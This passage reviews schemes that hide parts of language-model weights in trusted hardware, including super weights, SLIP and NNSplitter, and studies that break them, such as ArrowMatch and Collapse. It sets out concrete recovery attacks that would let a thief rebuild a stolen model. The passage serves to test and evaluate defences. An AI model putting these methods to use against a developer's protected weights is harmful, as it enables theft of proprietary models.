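Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. For example, if the inputs are 1, 200 and 1, a row with the weights 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gives 2.02, while a row with 0.01, 1.5 and 0.01 gives 300.02. In Llama-7B, the spikes were at input 7003 and output 3968 of the third block. The search needed only one prompt and no training data. After finding a super weight, they set it to zero and searched again until the large spikes had mostly gone.

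The spike lasts through the rest of the network because each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Restoring the spike but not the weight brought Llama-7B's accuracy back to only about 50%, so the spike explains less than half of the damage. The cause of the remaining damage is less clear, but removing the weight makes the model's probabilities for common words much too high. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model's most likely next word was "cold", at 81.4%. Without the super weight, it was "the", at 9.0%.

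### Removing and training super weights

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal test on five models, using weight positions that Yu and colleagues had found. The accuracies are for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
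|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

In five other models (three Llama models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B), Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights instead. Perplexity hardly changed, and no accuracy score changed by more than half a percentage point. The test doesn't establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal, because they never looked for activation spikes in these five models. It does show that a very large weight can be unimportant, as the 7,000 weights in Llama-7B had already shown.

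They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B by training only its super weights. Its accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to about 25%, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, although they ran this comparison only once. LoRA, a method that leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains a small correction to all of it, reached 68.77% on those matrices.

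The paper's label "super weights" is doubtful. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so a set of 100 or more must consist almost entirely of other weights. The paper's methods section describes the sets as the largest weights by magnitude, but its limitations section describes them as identified from activation spikes. All the runs used the same learning rate, and smaller steps might have done less harm. The experiment suggests that training only large weights works poorly, but it does not test whether a thief could restore a missing super weight, which is probably much easier.

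### Would shielding a super weight stop a thief?

Neither study includes an attacker, so the following example is inferred from their results. If a developer fine-tunes Llama-7B on private data and moves its super weight into the TEE, the exposed copy outputs gibberish. A developer who tests that copy without trying to repair it would conclude that the shielding works.

A thief needs the super weight's position and value. If the developer withheld the weight, the gap reveals its position. If the developer altered it instead, the thief can look up the position in Yu and colleagues' published list for common open models, or find it by running one prompt through the public model. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same positions in Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct as in the base models.

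The thief can copy a super weight's value from the public model. The value doesn't have to be exact, since Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 and found that making them somewhat larger even improved accuracy slightly. Subramanian and colleagues report that super weights changed in size by only 0.03% on average during fine-tuning with LoRA. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they applied LoRA to the attention matrices and most of the super weights are elsewhere.

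A model trained from scratch has no public counterpart, but the thief still has to find only one number. The input spike reveals its column, because the spike comes from earlier weights, which the thief has. Llama-7B's matrix has 4,096 rows, so trying 20 values in each row would take about 82,000 short tests. The thief can judge each test by the copy's perplexity on public text. If the layer's corrected output leaves the TEE unmasked, the thief can calculate the value from a single equation.

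Shielding super weights therefore gives little protection, even though they are extremely important to the model. A scheme like Magnitude would probably shield them, since they are among the largest weights. The exposed model would then fail badly, but a thief could fix the cause in minutes.

### SLIP: shielding the main components of a matrix

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, shield part of a matrix without choosing individual weights. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple ones:

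$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

Each term, or component, is a column $u_j$ times a row $v_j^{\top}$, both of length 1, and the singular value $\sigma_j$ gives the component's size. The columns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the rows. SLIP keeps the $k$ largest components on a secure machine, either a TEE or a cloud server, and exposes the sum of the rest:

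$$W_{\text{shielded}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{exposed}} = \sum_{j=k+1}^{r} \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Here is a matrix with the singular values 4 and 2, split into its two components:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the secure machine keeps the first component, every exposed weight is wrong, but the exposed matrix still gives the correct output for inputs in some directions. For the input (1, 1), the true output is (4, 4) and the exposed matrix gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the true output is (2, −2) and the exposed matrix gives the same result.

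The secure machine does little computation because it can store each component as a column and a row. For 50 components of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it needs about 410,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

Refael and colleagues chose the components with the largest singular values because removing them does great damage. They tested Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. In each model, for some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten components in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 into the thousands. The singular value is thus an importance score for components, and it has the same weakness as magnitude.

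### How much of a SLIP model can a thief recover?

The recovery test used only Phi-2. Refael and colleagues took five versions of the model with different exposed weights, plus one with random weights, and fine-tuned each for ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. All the exposed versions started no better than random. Those that exposed 92% to 97.5% of the model resisted recovery, and exposing more made recovery easier.

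Their attacker used LoRA and did not exploit the way SLIP divides a matrix. The paper itself shows how an attacker could. If SLIP hides only one component of a square matrix, the attacker can work out its direction, because it must be perpendicular to all the exposed ones. In the example above, the exposed component points along (1, −1), so the hidden one must point along (1, 1), and only its size is unknown. Refael and colleagues therefore require at least two hidden components.

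The same geometry still helps a thief when more than two components are hidden, though this is an inference and not a published attack. If a square matrix has no zero singular values and $k$ components are hidden, the thief can use the exposed part to find the $k$-dimensional spaces that contain the hidden columns and rows. That leaves $k^2$ unknown numbers. For 50 components of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this is 2,500 numbers, far fewer than the roughly 410,000 the secure machine stores. Rounding the exposed weights could make these spaces harder to determine, and the thief would still have to find 2,500 numbers for each matrix, but a test of the approach should include this attack.

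The attacker also had no public model from which a developer had fine-tuned the victim. Suppose there is one, with the weights 3.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 2.9 in place of 3, 1, 1 and 3. The public matrix's size along the hidden direction is half the sum of its entries, or 3.9, close to the true 4. Using that value, the thief recovers

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.95 & 1.95 \\ 1.95 & 1.95 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.95 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 2.95 \end{pmatrix},$$

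which is closer to the victim's matrix than the public one is. SLIP's designers mainly have in mind companies that train their own large models, where no such substitute exists. For a fine-tuned public model, the protection could be much weaker than the Phi-2 test suggests. There seems to be no published attack on SLIP itself yet.

### What SLIP's proofs cover

SLIP has a proof of security, which is rare among these schemes. The secure machine masks activations with one-time pads, and the proof shows that the masked messages reveal nothing about the hidden components. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to an attacker who returns false results, which the secure machine detects with near certainty.

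Both proofs assume that the split is safe, meaning that a thief who has the exposed part can do no better than one who only queries the model. Jain and colleagues call singular value decomposition a "heuristic" for finding such a split, and the first paper presents the existence of safe splits as a hypothesis. The cryptography protects the hidden part during use, but whether a thief needs that part still has to be tested by experiment.

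The masks also don't cover every activation. In the 2024 protocol, when the next layer is not split, the secure machine sends the current layer's output back unmasked. If a split layer sat between two unsplit ones, the device would see both its input and its output, and could set up equations for the hidden part. Splitting several layers in a row hides the values between them, and the recommended settings split whole blocks.

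Refael and colleagues calculate that SLIP with a cloud server would take 222 milliseconds for a simplified Llama 2, including 150 milliseconds of computation on the device. This estimate is too low because their formula counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once, although the device and the server have to exchange data at each of 70 split layers. Counting it once per layer would add about 2.4 seconds. A TEE in the same device would avoid the network delay, but it would still have to prepare the masks.

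### Attacks on fully disguised models

Other schemes for language models disguise whole matrices, so attacks on them provide only indirect evidence about shielding selected weights. The ArrowMatch attack broke several of these schemes by comparing the directions of exposed columns with those of public ones. Its designers then proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the directions of the exposed columns by adding a different multiple of one secret column to each.

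ArrowCloak stopped ArrowMatch but was itself broken about a year later. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that the shared secret column leaves a pattern across the whole matrix, which an attacker can detect and remove. The attack needs the exposed weights and the public model, but no queries or training data. In six tests on language, image classification, segmentation and image generation, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the victim models on 94.39% to 99.54% of the test inputs.

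Using more secret columns improved protection but required the TEE to store and compute much more. With 512 secret columns in a BERT language model, agreement fell to 48.05% on a task with two possible answers, about what guessing would give, but the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would require solving Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. To prove this, they would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak in the notation of that problem, which does not prove that it is hard to break.

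Zhou and colleagues (a different group from NNSplitter's designers) published a more general attack, Collapse, in September 2026. They showed that seven earlier schemes all use some combination of four operations: changing a few weights, adding a simple pattern to the whole matrix, rescaling columns and shuffling them. None of these operations hides the columns' directions well enough to prevent the attack. Across four models and six disguises, the stolen copies averaged 1.45 times the accuracy of the black-box baseline, close to the white-box limit of 1.46 times.

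Changing the disguise regularly can weaken it, because an attacker can compare the versions. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that also mixes columns and rows. Against it, Collapse did no better on average than the black-box baseline. They did not adapt the attack to this disguise, and in some cases the copy did clearly worse than the baseline, which suggests that a better attack is possible.

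Such disguises can also be slow. In a Python prototype, running one BERT block with the new disguise took 903 milliseconds. The graphics processor's work took less than 5 of those, and the rest were spent disguising, moving and restoring data. Running the block with ArrowCloak took about as long.

### NNSplitter on language models

Collapse also directly tests selective shielding, because one of the six disguises was NNSplitter's, which alters only about 0.002% of the weights. The table shows the results for two small Qwen language models. In MNLI, the models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, they judge whether a passage answers a question, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

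| Model | Task | Nothing shielded | NNSplitter, after Collapse | NNSplitter, unrepaired | Everything shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MNLI | 84.38% | 83.79% | 34.77% | 66.41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | QNLI | 91.99% | 89.84% | 50.00% | 62.11% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 94.14% | 94.34% | 49.02% | 51.17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MNLI | 91.41% | 89.26% | 34.18% | 72.36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | QNLI | 93.75% | 93.16% | 47.07% | 67.58% |
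| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SST-2 | 96.68% | 96.48% | 47.27% | 69.53% |

The exposed copies did about as well as guessing before repair and nearly as well as the victim models after Collapse. Over all ten combinations of model and task, including BERT and an image classifier, the repaired copies averaged 90.54%, compared with 62.51% when everything was shielded and 91.11% when nothing was. The attacker had closed 98% of the gap between full shielding and none.

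The attacker compared the exposed model with the public one to find the false weights, replaced the suspected weights with public values, and then fine-tuned the copy on no more than 1% of the training data. NNSplitter's own fine-tuning test did not include this comparison. In a separate test on BERT, against a disguise that combined all four operations, Collapse found over 99% of the altered weights, and over 99% of the weights it flagged had been altered. The result supports the argument that NNSplitter's protection depends on hiding the positions of the altered weights, and that a public model reveals them.

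Zhou and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested classification but not writing. They reproduced the kind of change that NNSplitter makes to a matrix, but it's unclear from the published description whether they also used its controller to choose the weights. The black-box baseline also looks too low, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. For the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, its accuracy was 51.17%, barely above guessing, although the attacker had about 670 labelled reviews. Despite these limits, the repaired copies almost matched the victims.

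All the victim models in these tests started as public models. A developer who starts from a public model can keep every privately trained weight in the TEE, as Li and colleagues did when they extended TEESlice to language models. Collapse's method of finding and replacing the false weights would not work on a language model without a public counterpart. The closest evidence for such a model is SLIP's recovery test on Phi-2.
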